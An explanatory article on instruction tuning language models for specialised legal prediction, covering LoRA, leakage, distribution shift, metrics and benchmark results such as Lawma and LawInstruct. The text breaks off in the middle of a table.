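# Instruction tuning of language models for specialised prediction, and whether the gains transfer

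## What instruction tuning is and what transfer means here

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on examples that each pair a written instruction and an input with the desired answer. Chatbot developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Researchers in law, medicine and finance use it to train models that read a court file, a patient's record or a company report and return a single expert prediction, such as how the court will rule or which legal category the case falls into. Tuning usually improves predictions on new cases of the kind in the training set. It is much less clear that it produces transfer, which here means improvement on data or tasks unlike those in the tuning set, such as cases from another court, the law of another country or a different type of document.

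### From next-word prediction to a tuned model

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the text, but Hanada (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* how a model can still learn tasks this way. For example, web pages contain English phrases followed by their French translations, and a model that can translate will predict such pages better. However, a purely pretrained model is awkward to use. Given a question, it may produce more related questions, since that is also a plausible continuation.

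Instruction tuning fixes this with the same mathematics and different data, as Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, point out. Write x for the instruction together with the input, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the correct answer. The training loss on one record is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, given everything before it. The sum runs over the answer alone, so the model gets no credit for being able to reproduce the input. Training consists of changing the weights, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the average loss over all records.

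A legal example makes this concrete. Political scientists who study the US Supreme Court keep a database that notes, for each decision, whether the Court overruled one of its own precedents. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *Lawma*, turned that entry into a written task. Here is one record of the kind, with the task in paraphrase and a well-known 1991 death-penalty case as the input:

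| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Below is an opinion of the US Supreme Court. Decide whether, according to the opinion, this decision overruled any earlier decision of the same Court. Count it as overruling if the majority writes that it disapproves an earlier decision or no longer regards it as good law. Do not count it if the majority merely distinguishes the earlier decision, that is, finds that it does not govern the present facts. |
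| Input | The complete majority opinion in *Payne v. Tennessee* |
| Question | Did the Court overrule one or more of its own precedents? A. Yes. B. No. |
| Answer | A |

The answer is one token long, so the loss has a single term. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 before tuning, the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. At 0.95 it would be 0.05, and at 0.1 it would be 2.30, so a confident mistake on a training record is expensive. (Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right on new cases is the separate problem of calibration.)

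Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources and produces a second model as big as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, proposed a less demanding method that has since become standard. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the layer multiplies its input by W + BA. Training changes only B and A. The rank r can be very small. In GPT-3, whose internal vectors have 12,288 entries, a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million weights, but with a rank of 4, LoRA trains only about 98,000 weights in its place.

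B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and tuning begins from the original model. A constant factor, α/r, scales BA. After training, one can add the scaled product to W permanently, and the tuned model then runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each attention layer of GPT-3 and cut the file to be saved from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculate that a hundred specialised versions take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. These savings make tuning feasible for a law faculty or a hospital. Although training leaves W untouched, it may still change the rest of the model's behaviour, because BA acts on every input, including those unrelated to court opinions.

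### Prompting, continued pretraining and classifiers

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples, and relies on what the model learned in earlier training. Prompting with examples is called in-context learning, although Hanada remarks that this is an unusual sense of "learning" because no weights change. Long documents leave room for few examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could typically fit 15 solved opinions into the prompts of Meta's Llama 3 models, while a tuning set can hold thousands.

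Continued pretraining changes the weights by training on raw text. For a legal model, for example, a developer collects judgments, statutes and briefs and trains the model to predict the next token in them, without instructions or answers. In Zeng and Huang's view, this gives the model basic knowledge of a field, including its vocabulary and style, but no practice in carrying out tasks. Their experiments suggest that the order of the stages matters. They built a statistics model from a small Llama model with 3 billion weights. The versions that started from the bare pretrained model never reached useful statistical reasoning, even after instruction tuning, but starting from the version that Meta had already instruction-tuned for general use worked. The experiments covered only one small model family and one subject, but the result fits the usual practice of starting specialised tuning from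 a model that can already follow instructions.

A conventional classifier, an older tool that is still a serious alternative, has a fixed list of outcomes and returns a probability for each. Some classifiers are small language models with an extra output layer; others use a table of features, such as the area of law and the type of plaintiff. Neither kind can handle a question outside its list, and adding an outcome means training it again. An instruction-tuned model writes its answer as text, so anyone can ask it a different question without retraining it, though the answer may be worthless. This is why the question of transfer to new tasks arises for tuned language models but hardly does for classifiers.

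The phrase "instruction tuning" also covers training sets that differ widely in size and variety. FLAN, the Google study that introduced the method, mixed 62 datasets of many kinds, while a specialised project may use the same loss function on a few hundred records from a single task.

### What makes a prediction specialised

Deciding whether a judicial opinion disapproves a precedent or only distinguishes it takes legal training, whereas any fluent reader can tell whether a film review is favourable. Labels for the legal task therefore have to come from experts or people they have taught, which makes the labels scarce and open to dispute. In a database of decisions by the US federal courts of appeals, coders agreed perfectly on which circuit had decided a case, but only 76% of the time on a question about the weight of the evidence. When coders disagree that often, a model's score against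 their labels has a rough ceiling, above which further gains in accuracy are hard to interpret.

The documents are also long. About 12% of the opinions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected run past 8,000 tokens, and the sentence that determines the answer can be anywhere in the text. More than a quarter of their tasks have over ten possible labels.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on its direction. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023), a survey of language models in law, notes in its account of the overruling task that lawyers have to check that a case is still valid before they rely on it. If a model misses an overruling, a lawyer may cite an overruled case in a brief. If it wrongly flags a valid case, someone spends ten minutes reading. Medicine has the same asymmetry between a missed tumour and an unnecessary scan. The training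 loss ignores this difference and penalises a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" equally when the model gives them with equal probability.

### Forecasting and labelling

The literature uses the word "prediction" for both labelling and forecasting. The overruling example is labelling, because the opinion already reports the Court's decision and the model has to find and classify it. Forecasting means using documents that exist before a decision to estimate what the court will decide.

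The field's standard term, legal judgment prediction, does not make clear whether a model is forecasting an unknown outcome. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* uses it for predicting an outcome from the relevant facts and laws, with separate subtasks for the charge, the applicable statute and the length of the sentence. Those facts often come from the judgment itself, written by a judge who already knew the result. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) therefore distinguishes three tasks, which are identifying an outcome that the text states, sorting finished judgments by outcome after researchers have removed the verdict, and forecasting an outcome that nobody knows yet. A model may succeed at the second task because the court's account of the facts leans towards its conclusion. This is leakage, information in the input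 that gives away the answer and would be missing in real use.

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, cite a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 (7%) did so. Many of the others gave the model a text that included the verdict. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, a study of the European Court of Human Rights, suspect that true forecasting is rare because data is lacking. This seems right, since courts publish judgments far more readily than case files.

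In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) assembled 102,721 American civil cases with 835,190 filings and court orders. At each filing, they made a new forecast of whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. To avoid using information from the future, they dropped the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date, drew comparisons only with cases resolved before the case being forecast began, and trained on the earliest 80% of cases and tested on the latest 20%. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome.

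The forecaster was a conventional classifier, working on 98 features that include measures of how similar earlier cases ended, so the result is not evidence for or against instruction tuning. It does help in interpreting scores, because 61% might be close to the best possible for a forecaster working from the record, even though the same score would mean that a model labelling three clearly stated outcomes was broken. For about one document in twenty, the classifier gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, and it was right 95 to 97% of the time on those documents. In the most uncertain cases, adding text, comparable cases and details of judges and law firms to a basic set of features brought no gain. Lera and colleagues cannot tell whether the law is indeterminate in these cases or whether the parties know things that the record does not contain.

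### The ladder of transfer

For most of the field's history, language processing researchers tested models on a random sample of the same dataset they had trained them on. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers that use harder tests, and sorted them partly by whether the domain, period, language or task differs between training and test. They also describe the difference in terms of probability. If x is the input and y the label, the data follow a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and either factor can change between training and test.

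Statisticians have names for the main cases, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. In prior probability shift, the base rates p(y) change, but cases with a given label look as they did before. In concept shift, the rule relating inputs to labels changes, so the same input now calls for a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives examples of the last two. During a pandemic, the same symptoms point to the disease more often because more people have it, which is prior probability shift. A patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia, which is concept shift. In law, an overruling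 can cause concept shift immediately, because the same facts will from then on lead to a different result.

With those terms, the steps by which a tuned model can move away from its training data look like this:

| Step | Inputs | Base rates | Rule linking input to outcome | Set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same court | Similar, with drift over time | Similar, with drift over time | The same until the law changes | The same |
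| Another court in the same country | Other disputes, other habits of writing | Often very different | Largely the same law, sometimes another standard of review | Usually the same |
| Another country | Different, often in another language | Different | Different law | Often different |
| Another kind of document | Different text about similar cases | The same only if the cases are the same | Different, because the text carries other information | The same or wider |
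| Another task | Possibly identical | New | New | New |

The order is for convenience. Moving from judgments to complaints within a single court may well hurt performance more than moving to a neighbouring court, because complaints lack the phrases that signalled the outcome in judgments. The pool of cases also changes. A third of the lawsuits in Lera and colleagues' sample were settled, and a collection of judgments leaves out settled cases.

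Even at the lowest step, good results on cases outside the tuning set may not show transfer. Published opinions are all over the internet, and general models were probably pretrained on many of them, possibly including the test cases. Hupkes and colleagues complain that nobody can properly check this without access to the pretraining data.

The kind of shift also determines what it takes to repair a model. Suppose a model correctly gives an opinion a 50% chance of being a "yes" in a court where one case in ten is a "yes". The odds were 1 to 9 before reading the opinion and are even afterwards, so the text multiplied them by nine. In a court where half of all cases are a "yes" and the texts otherwise look the same, the same opinion should get odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. A prediction of 50% would be far too low there, but anyone who knows the new base rate can correct it with simple arithmetic.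 If the rule has changed, somebody has to label new cases.

Transfer is measured by comparing a model's scores on the same outside data before and after tuning. Suppose a general model gets 50% of cases right in a second court, and after tuning on the first court's cases it gets 80% right in the first court and 60% in the second. The tuning has transferred because it raised accuracy by ten points in a court it didn't cover, even though the tuned model scores 20 points lower there than in the first court. If accuracy in the second court had fallen to 45% after tuning, that would be negative transfer.

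### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the majority-class baseline

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, stresses that it therefore depends on how common each label is in the test set. This is why accuracy needs to be compared with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label without reading the input.

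Macro-F1 gives rare labels more weight by averaging the F1 scores of all labels equally, whether a label covers ninety cases or ten. A label's F1 score is twice the number of correct predictions of that label, divided by the sum of the number of times the model predicted it and the number of times it was true. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of the label that were right) and recall (the share of the label's true cases that the model found).

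In a hypothetical set of 100 opinions, 10 overrule a precedent. A model finds 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. The same model then has the same success rates on each kind of opinion in an imaginary court where 50 opinions in 100 overrule a precedent.

| | Accuracy | F1 for "yes" | F1 for "no" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First court, always "no" | 90% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| First court, model | 87% | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
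| Second court, always "no" | 50% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Second court, same model | 75% | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

In the first court, the model is less accurate than a rule that ignores the text, even though that rule is useless to a lawyer looking for overruled cases. The model's accuracy is 12 points lower in the second court, although its ability to tell the two kinds of opinion apart is unchanged. A paper that reported only the two accuracies would make the model seem to transfer poorly. Macro-F1 also changes, though less. Opitz shows that it too depends on the base rates, unlike the unweighted average of recall over the labels, which is 0.75 for this model in both courts.

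There are other reasons to read published figures with care. Two formulas share the name macro-F1, and Opitz notes that their results can differ by as much as 0.5; the one above is more common. Some researchers also change the base rates on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed examples with the most common answer in each task until it made up no more than half of the total. This stops a model from scoring well by always giving that answer, but it also means that their accuracies are not what a user would get on opinions as they arrive. Finally, a baseline applies only to the test set it was calculated on. Plaintiff losses were the most common outcome among all the cases of Lera and colleagues, at 44%, but settlements were the most common among the documents of their later test cases, at 45%.

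### Four views of what tuning achieves

Researchers draw four different conclusions about specialised tuning. Some argue that a small model trained on the exact task will beat a much larger general model, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for labelling US court opinions. Others, following FLAN, favour training on many tasks, which they argue builds a skill that carries over to tasks outside the training set. Sceptics argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, so tuning changes the form of its answers more than their accuracy. A fourth group thinks specialised tuning is now unnecessary because general models are good enough when given a careful prompt.

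## The case for a small model trained on the target task

People who study courts often need the same few facts from thousands of opinions, such as the area of law, which side won and whether the outcome was liberal or conservative. Advocates of specialised tuning argue that most of what a large general model can do is irrelevant to this work. AI companies sell one broad model to everybody because tuning a separate one for each customer would cost too much, but a researcher with a specific question doesn't face that constraint. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend labelling a few hundred cases by hand, tuning a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on them, and using it to label the rest. A small model can also run on the user's own hardware. Carvalho Neto (2026), in *LegalBench-BR*, notes that this matters to Brazilian law firms because bar rules and data protection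 law make it hard to send case files to an outside company's servers.

### Lawma and the CaselawQA benchmark

The best evidence for this view comes from two databases that political scientists built by hand. One covers US Supreme Court decisions since 1946, and the other covers a sample of federal appeals court decisions since 1925. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the entries into 260 multiple-choice tasks, 38 of them about the Supreme Court, and matched them with the majority opinions in 24,916 cases. The tasks all involve labelling rather than forecasting, and range from naming the area of law to judging the ideological direction of a ruling.

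They split the data by case, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so no model could train on a test opinion, even with a different question attached. The benchmark, CaselawQA, has 10,000 questions about the test cases, half from each database. Always giving the most common answer for each task gets 40% of the questions right.

The team then tuned five small models on all 260 tasks at once and called them Lawma. It gave the general models the same task descriptions and asked them to think step by step before answering, but did not refine the prompts for particular tasks.

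| Model | Number of weights | Accuracy on CaselawQA |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | – | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 8 billion | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untuned | 70 billion | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | not public | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not public | 78% |
| Lawma 135M | 135 million | 77% |
| Lawma 1B | 1 billion | 85% |
| Lawma 8B | 8 billion | 87% |

Lawma 8B is a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so its 28-point gain in accuracy came from tuning alone. The smallest Lawma model has about one five-hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.3 70B but beat it by six points. In an April 2025 revision of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report 82 or 83% accuracy for the smallest model and 88% for a new 70-billion-weight Lawma. Lawma 8B leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by eight or nine points in both versions, but the smallest model beats Claude in one version and only ties with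 it in the other. The revision also mentions that Claude ran without its extended reasoning mode, which may have lowered its accuracy.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On 88 of the 260 tasks, untuned Llama 3.3 70B did not do significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Neither did Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it had to identify the ideological direction of the lower court's ruling from the Supreme Court's opinion. Lawma 8B scored 30 points higher on that task. Its accuracy was between 75 and 95% on most tasks, but it also did badly on a substantial number.

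General legal training was a poor substitute for training on the task. SaulLM 54B, a version of the general model Mixtral further pretrained and instruction-tuned on legal text, scored 47%, only four points above Mixtral. LEGAL-BERT, a small model pretrained on legal documents, scored 24%, well below the 40% baseline, partly because it can read only 512 tokens at a time and most of the opinions are longer. Putting solved examples in the prompt did not help the largest Llama model tested that way. Within the Llama 3 family, accuracy rose with pretraining compute, but more and more slowly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded that waiting for bigger general models would bring only moderate improvements.

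### How many labels it takes

Lawma's training set held hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, far more than most researchers could produce, so the team also tested smaller training sets on ten tasks of particular interest to legal scholars. For each task, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10, 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 examples. They ran each size five times with different random samples, because results from a small sample depend heavily on which examples it contains. On seven of the ten tasks, hundreds of examples were enough to match or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and accuracy was still rising at 1,000.

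To save money, they scored Claude on only 100 examples per task. If it got 70 of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about nine points either way, so an apparent tie on a single task is weak evidence. A result that holds on seven tasks out of ten is harder to attribute to luck. The conference paper's summary puts the requirement at "a few dozen to a few hundred" labels, but the revision raises it to between a few hundred and a thousand, which is the safer figure for planning. By the paper's estimate, a research assistant can label dozens of examples an hour. At two dozen an hour, a thousand labels would take about 42 hours, which is manageable for one study.

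Adding related tasks to the training data can work better than training on the target task alone. When all the available training data was used, a model trained for one pass over all 260 tasks beat a model trained only on the target task in seven of ten cases. Further training on a single task improved the finished Lawma 8B in only three of the ten, by a few points each. This is probably because the tasks overlap, so training on all of them supplies many more relevant examples. The training data still needs to include the target task, since a model tuned only on the appeals-court tasks remained far behind Lawma 8B on the Supreme Court tasks.

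### The distance from human coders

A tuned model can beat a general model and still be less reliable than a trained person. For some entries in the appeals-court database, two or more people coded the same cases, which shows how often they agreed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared these agreement rates with Lawma 8B's accuracy, which they first corrected because they had removed examples with the most common answer.

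| Question about the appeals-court decision | Agreement between coders | Lawma 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit decided the case | 100% | 93.2% |
| General area of law | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| What the court did with the ruling under appeal | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| Ideological direction | 94% | 80.5% |
| Where the case began | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| Weight of the evidence | 76% | 78.7% |

The model scored an average of 7.6 points below the coders across the appeals-court tasks. The shortfall on ideological direction is the most serious because political scientists use that entry to test theories about how judges decide.

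On the question about the weight of the evidence, the model matched the database more often than the coders matched each other. This may be chance, since the agreement rates come from only 250 cases (Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, 2026, *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*). But a model can also beat the agreement rate without luck. Suppose a question has two options and each coder independently gives the usual answer with probability p. Two coders then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always gives the usual answer matches a coder's label with probability p. If the coders agree 76% of the time, p is about 86%. The best possible score is therefore somewhat higher than the agreement rate, and Lawma 8B probably has more room for improvement than the table suggests.

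### Results on other legal tasks

*LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) classified single sentences from Texas criminal appeals, rather than whole opinions, as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or something else. Llama 3 8B was tuned on 2,585 sentences and tested on 647, of which 62% were facts. The tuned model got 85.3% right. With prompting, the same model got at most 75.9%, using a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered accuracy, in one series of tests from 67.2% with none to 53.9% with a hundred.

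The nine-point lead probably overstates the benefit of tuning, because 85.3% was the best result from 36 training settings. The first tuned model, before that search, scored 80.4%. The labels had also changed in between: GPT-4 flagged sentences that might be mislabelled, and human reviewers confirmed or rejected the changes. LEGAL-BERT, trained as a conventional classifier, reached 81.3%, so most of the benefit came from the labelled sentences and little from the instruction format. However, LEGAL-BERT found only about a third of the 34 test sentences that state a rule.

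*LAMUS* provides little evidence on how tuned models compare with commercial ones. The only commercial model it tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5.41% with every type of prompt, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to trouble reading its output. Of the 647 test sentences, 35 (5.41%) belong to the category "Others". If the scoring program could not read any of Gemini's answers and labelled them all "Others", the score would be 5.41% regardless of what Gemini wrote.

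Carvalho Neto tested language models on sorting appeals from the state court of Santa Catarina, Brazil, into civil, consumer, tax, administrative and criminal law. A Portuguese model with 110 million weights, tuned with LoRA as a classifier, got 87.6% right, compared with 65.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 60.0% for GPT-4o mini. Both general models tended to call a case civil when the category was unclear. On administrative law, the tuned model's F1 score was 0.91 and Haiku's was 0.08.

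The test set has only 105 cases, but a gap of 22 points is too wide to be sampling error. The labels are a bigger problem. Haiku produced the initial labels from a detailed prompt, and fixed rules then changed 196 of the 3,105, using clues such as the name of the court chamber. The other 94% are Haiku's own answers. In the test, Haiku got a shorter prompt that asked for a single word, so much of its poor score probably reflects the change of prompt. The tuned model could learn the rules behind the corrections, because its input was a summary of the court's metadata that included the chamber's name. Before Carvalho Neto balanced the test set, when 78% of the cases were civil, Haiku scored 94.5%. The study is weak evidence that tuning beats a well-prompted general model, though it shows how badly a general model can do on the rarer categories when the prompt is careless.

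Neither *LegalBench-BR* nor *LAMUS* compares its tuned models with a strong commercial one. In *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of expert annotations on negligence cases, a specialised model called Thomson Small scored 7.3 F1 points higher than the model it was built from at marking the passages that contain a court's reasoning, with higher precision but somewhat lower recall. *AnnoCaseLaw* does not attribute the improvement to legal specialisation alone, because Thomson Small was also trained on non-legal material.

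### What the labelled examples teach

Tuning probably helps with these tasks because the correct answer depends on conventions that the prompt leaves out or states only in part. Coders work from a codebook, a manual with definitions of each category and rules for doubtful cases. In the codebook for the appeals-court database, a taxpayer's win in a federal tax case counts as conservative, whoever the taxpayer is. If an environmental group defeats a government regulation, the group's win and the regulation's defeat suggest opposite ideological directions. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "liberal" will get some of these cases wrong, however well it interprets the opinion. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found in early trials that their model did better when the prompt avoided the words "liberal" and "conservative", because the model's associations with those words interfered less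 with the codebook's definitions.

*LAMUS* provides a small example of a prompt that omits a labelling convention. Human annotators are told to label a sentence "rule" if it cites a rule and then applies it to the case. The basic prompt for the models leaves this out and defines analysis as the "application of law to fact", which would put the same sentence under "analysis". A model could therefore follow the prompt perfectly and still be marked wrong. Training on enough labelled sentences can teach a model how the annotators actually apply the labels.

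Even the full codebook may not be enough. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues asked four senior law students to label paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions by their style of reasoning. "Formal" paragraphs apply the law as a closed system of rules, "grand" ones weigh social and political consequences, and the rest do neither. The students needed weeks of practice, regular discussion of disputed paragraphs and a decision chart to become consistent. Their final agreement was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

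GPT-4 received the codebook's definitions and, in other runs, its examples or steps based on the decision chart. The tuned models learned from about 2,000 labelled paragraphs.

| F1 score | Formal | Grand | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGAL-BERT, tuned | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4, definitions | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, examples | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

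When given the definitions, GPT-4 found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it labelled formal were formal. It applied the label much more broadly than the students did. The published macro-F1 for this run, 0.22, is less than half the average of the three class scores, so comparing the classes one by one is safer. Thalken and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have raised GPT-4's scores. Their tuned models were conventional classifiers, so the experiment supports training on the target task in general rather than instruction tuning in particular.

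A model trained in this way may learn the habits of one team of annotators. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three annotators answered fourteen questions about the legal philosophy of recent Supreme Court opinions and reached only moderate agreement (0.474 on a similar scale). The project kept all three sets of labels instead of merging them into one official set. A model tuned on any one set would score higher against that set than against the other two.

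Labelled examples also show how often each answer occurs, which improves the model's guesses in doubtful cases. Unlike a codebook's definitions, these frequencies may not hold in another court.

### Whether newer general models have caught up

One objection to these comparisons is that the general models are old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 date from early 2025, and GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are older. There appear to be no published CaselawQA scores for models released in 2026, but some of these models have scores on LegalBench, a separate collection of 162 legal tasks. On Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 scores 88.56% and Gemini 4 Argon 88.30%. These scores are close to Lawma 8B's 87%, but the questions are different, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not run their tuned models on LegalBench. The tuned models are also old, since Lawma 8B was built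 from a 2024 model. Tuning a newer model might give better results, although going from 8 to 70 billion weights added only about two points in the revised paper.

The closest thing to an up-to-date test comes from Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, who set out to code all of the roughly 440,000 published opinions of the federal courts of appeals. They used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight general model from mid-2025, without tuning it. They asked it for facts such as the type of case, the party whose interests mattered and the outcome, rather than for the ideological direction of the ruling. A short program then applied the codebook's rules to those facts. They checked the results against the same hand-coded database that supplied Lawma's appeals-court labels.

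| Agreement with the hand-coded database | Lawma 8B, tuned | Qwen3-235B, untuned |
|---|---|---|
| General area of law | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| What the court did with the ruling under appeal | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| Ideological direction | 80.5% | 81.9% |

The comparison is only indicative, because the test cases differ and Qwen got credit for matching either issue when the database listed two. Even so, the tuned model leads by only about three points on the first question and four on the second, and it has no lead on ideological direction, where the codebook's conventions matter most. Writing the conventions out as rules seems to have worked about as well as learning them from examples. In spot checks on about 1,000 cases, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed about as well as Qwen with this method, so the result is not specific to Qwen.

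Writing the prompts still took human labour. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec coded 226 cases by hand, about as many labels as the smaller tuning runs for Lawma used, and revised the prompts against them until accuracy stopped improving. They cite one study in which GPT-4 matched human coders on a simple Supreme Court task and tuning added nothing, and another in which general models had trouble following real codebooks and improved substantially with instruction tuning. Tuning may therefore help most when a codebook is long and its distinctions are fine. Qwen's accuracy fell to 54.1% on the database's more than 200 narrow issue codes, some of which are nearly identical. Labelled examples might help there, but some of the codes have only a handful of cases.

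## The case that training on many tasks builds skill that carries over

Labelling a few hundred cases makes sense for a researcher who wants to ask the same question of thousands of documents. Much legal work is less predictable, though. A firm may need to sort leases one month and look for unusual arbitration clauses the next, and nobody will label a training set for a question that comes up once. For users like these, supporters of many-task tuning propose training a model on dozens of tasks, each with its own written instruction. They argue that the model gets better at working out what an instruction requires, and that this skill carries over to new tasks. Researchers can test this by keeping a task out of training and checking whether the model improves on it anyway.

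### FLAN and the held-out task

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, ran this check on FLAN. They started from a Google model with 137 billion weights that had only been pretrained. They rewrote 62 public datasets as written tasks, with ten wordings for each, and sorted them into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). A dataset counted as unseen only if the training set contained nothing from its cluster. To test inference, for example, they trained a separate model without any inference datasets, and also left out paraphrase detection because the two tasks are so similar.

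Given only an instruction, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The comparison used the instruction wording that had worked best for each dataset on separate development data. The gains were largest on tasks naturally posed as instructions, such as translation and answering questions about a passage. FLAN beat its own starting model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph.

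Two further experiments support the idea that FLAN had learned something general. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same data without instructions, or with only the task and dataset names in their place, performance on held-out tasks was much worse. When they increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, one at a time, average performance on three held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference. Performance had not levelled off by the seventh cluster.

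When Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights, only the two largest improved on held-out tasks. The other three got worse, an effect called negative transfer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. Later results show that small models can also improve on held-out tasks, though they still tend to transfer less. This matters for specialised tuning because 8 billion weights is a typical size for a model that a university or law firm can tune.

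FLAN is now mainly of historical interest, because developers give nearly every general model this kind of training before release. The untuned models in most later comparisons therefore already have its gains. The open question is whether further training on many tasks from a single field adds anything.

### LawInstruct's gains

Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried this for law in *LawInstruct*. They collected 58 legal datasets from 17 jurisdictions in 24 languages and wrote instructions for them, which gave almost 12 million examples. The collection includes judgment prediction for courts in Brazil, India, South Korea, Switzerland and Turkey, along with bar exam questions, contract analysis and summarisation. They used it to tune Flan-T5, a family of open-weight Google models that had already had FLAN-style training. The study used four sizes, from Small (about 60 million weights)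 to XXL (11 billion).

The main training runs used much less varied data than those totals suggest. Half of it was general instruction data, and the legal half came only from the English datasets whose licences allow commercial use. Each run processed 2,000 batches of 64, or about 128,000 sequences.

Niklaus and colleagues tested the models on LegalBench, averaging the scores over its five categories of legal reasoning.

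| Flan-T5 size | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.3 | 34.9 | 9.6 |
| Base | 29.9 | 44.9 | 15.0 |
| XL | 50.1 | 58.1 | 8.0 |
| XXL | 31.3 | 59.6 | 28.3 |

Many of the test tasks were not new to the models, which could account for some of these gains. By the paper's count, 100 LegalBench tasks draw on datasets that are also in LawInstruct. Niklaus and colleagues therefore prepared two shorter versions of the benchmark, one without any task that shares a dataset, which leaves 61, and one without tasks that resemble a training task, which leaves 97. They write that they hold out overlapping tasks unless they specify otherwise. However, the gains in the table appear to cover the whole benchmark, because the accompanying analysis discusses contract tasks that a shorter version would have dropped. In the paper's later experiments, the untuned models have different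 scores, which fit a shortened benchmark. The gains there are 10.7, 12.7, 10.8 and 26.5 points, so overlap doesn't explain the improvement.

The XXL model's 28-point gain has a different problem and is best disregarded. Before tuning, the model scored almost 19 points lower than XL, a much smaller model from the same family. The LegalBench team had published a score of 60.1 for the same untuned model, and the tuned model scored half a point below that. Niklaus and colleagues checked the prompts and settings with the LegalBench team but could not find the cause of the discrepancy. Their best guess is that the model behaves differently after conversion between two software systems. XL's gain of six to eight points is much more believable, because its untuned score of 50.1 is close to the published 51.9. The paper has no outside scores for the two smallest models.

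### General data did most of the work

Niklaus and colleagues also tuned each model on legal data alone and on general data alone. The scores below are for a shortened benchmark.

| Flan-T5 size | Untuned | Legal data only | General data only | Both |
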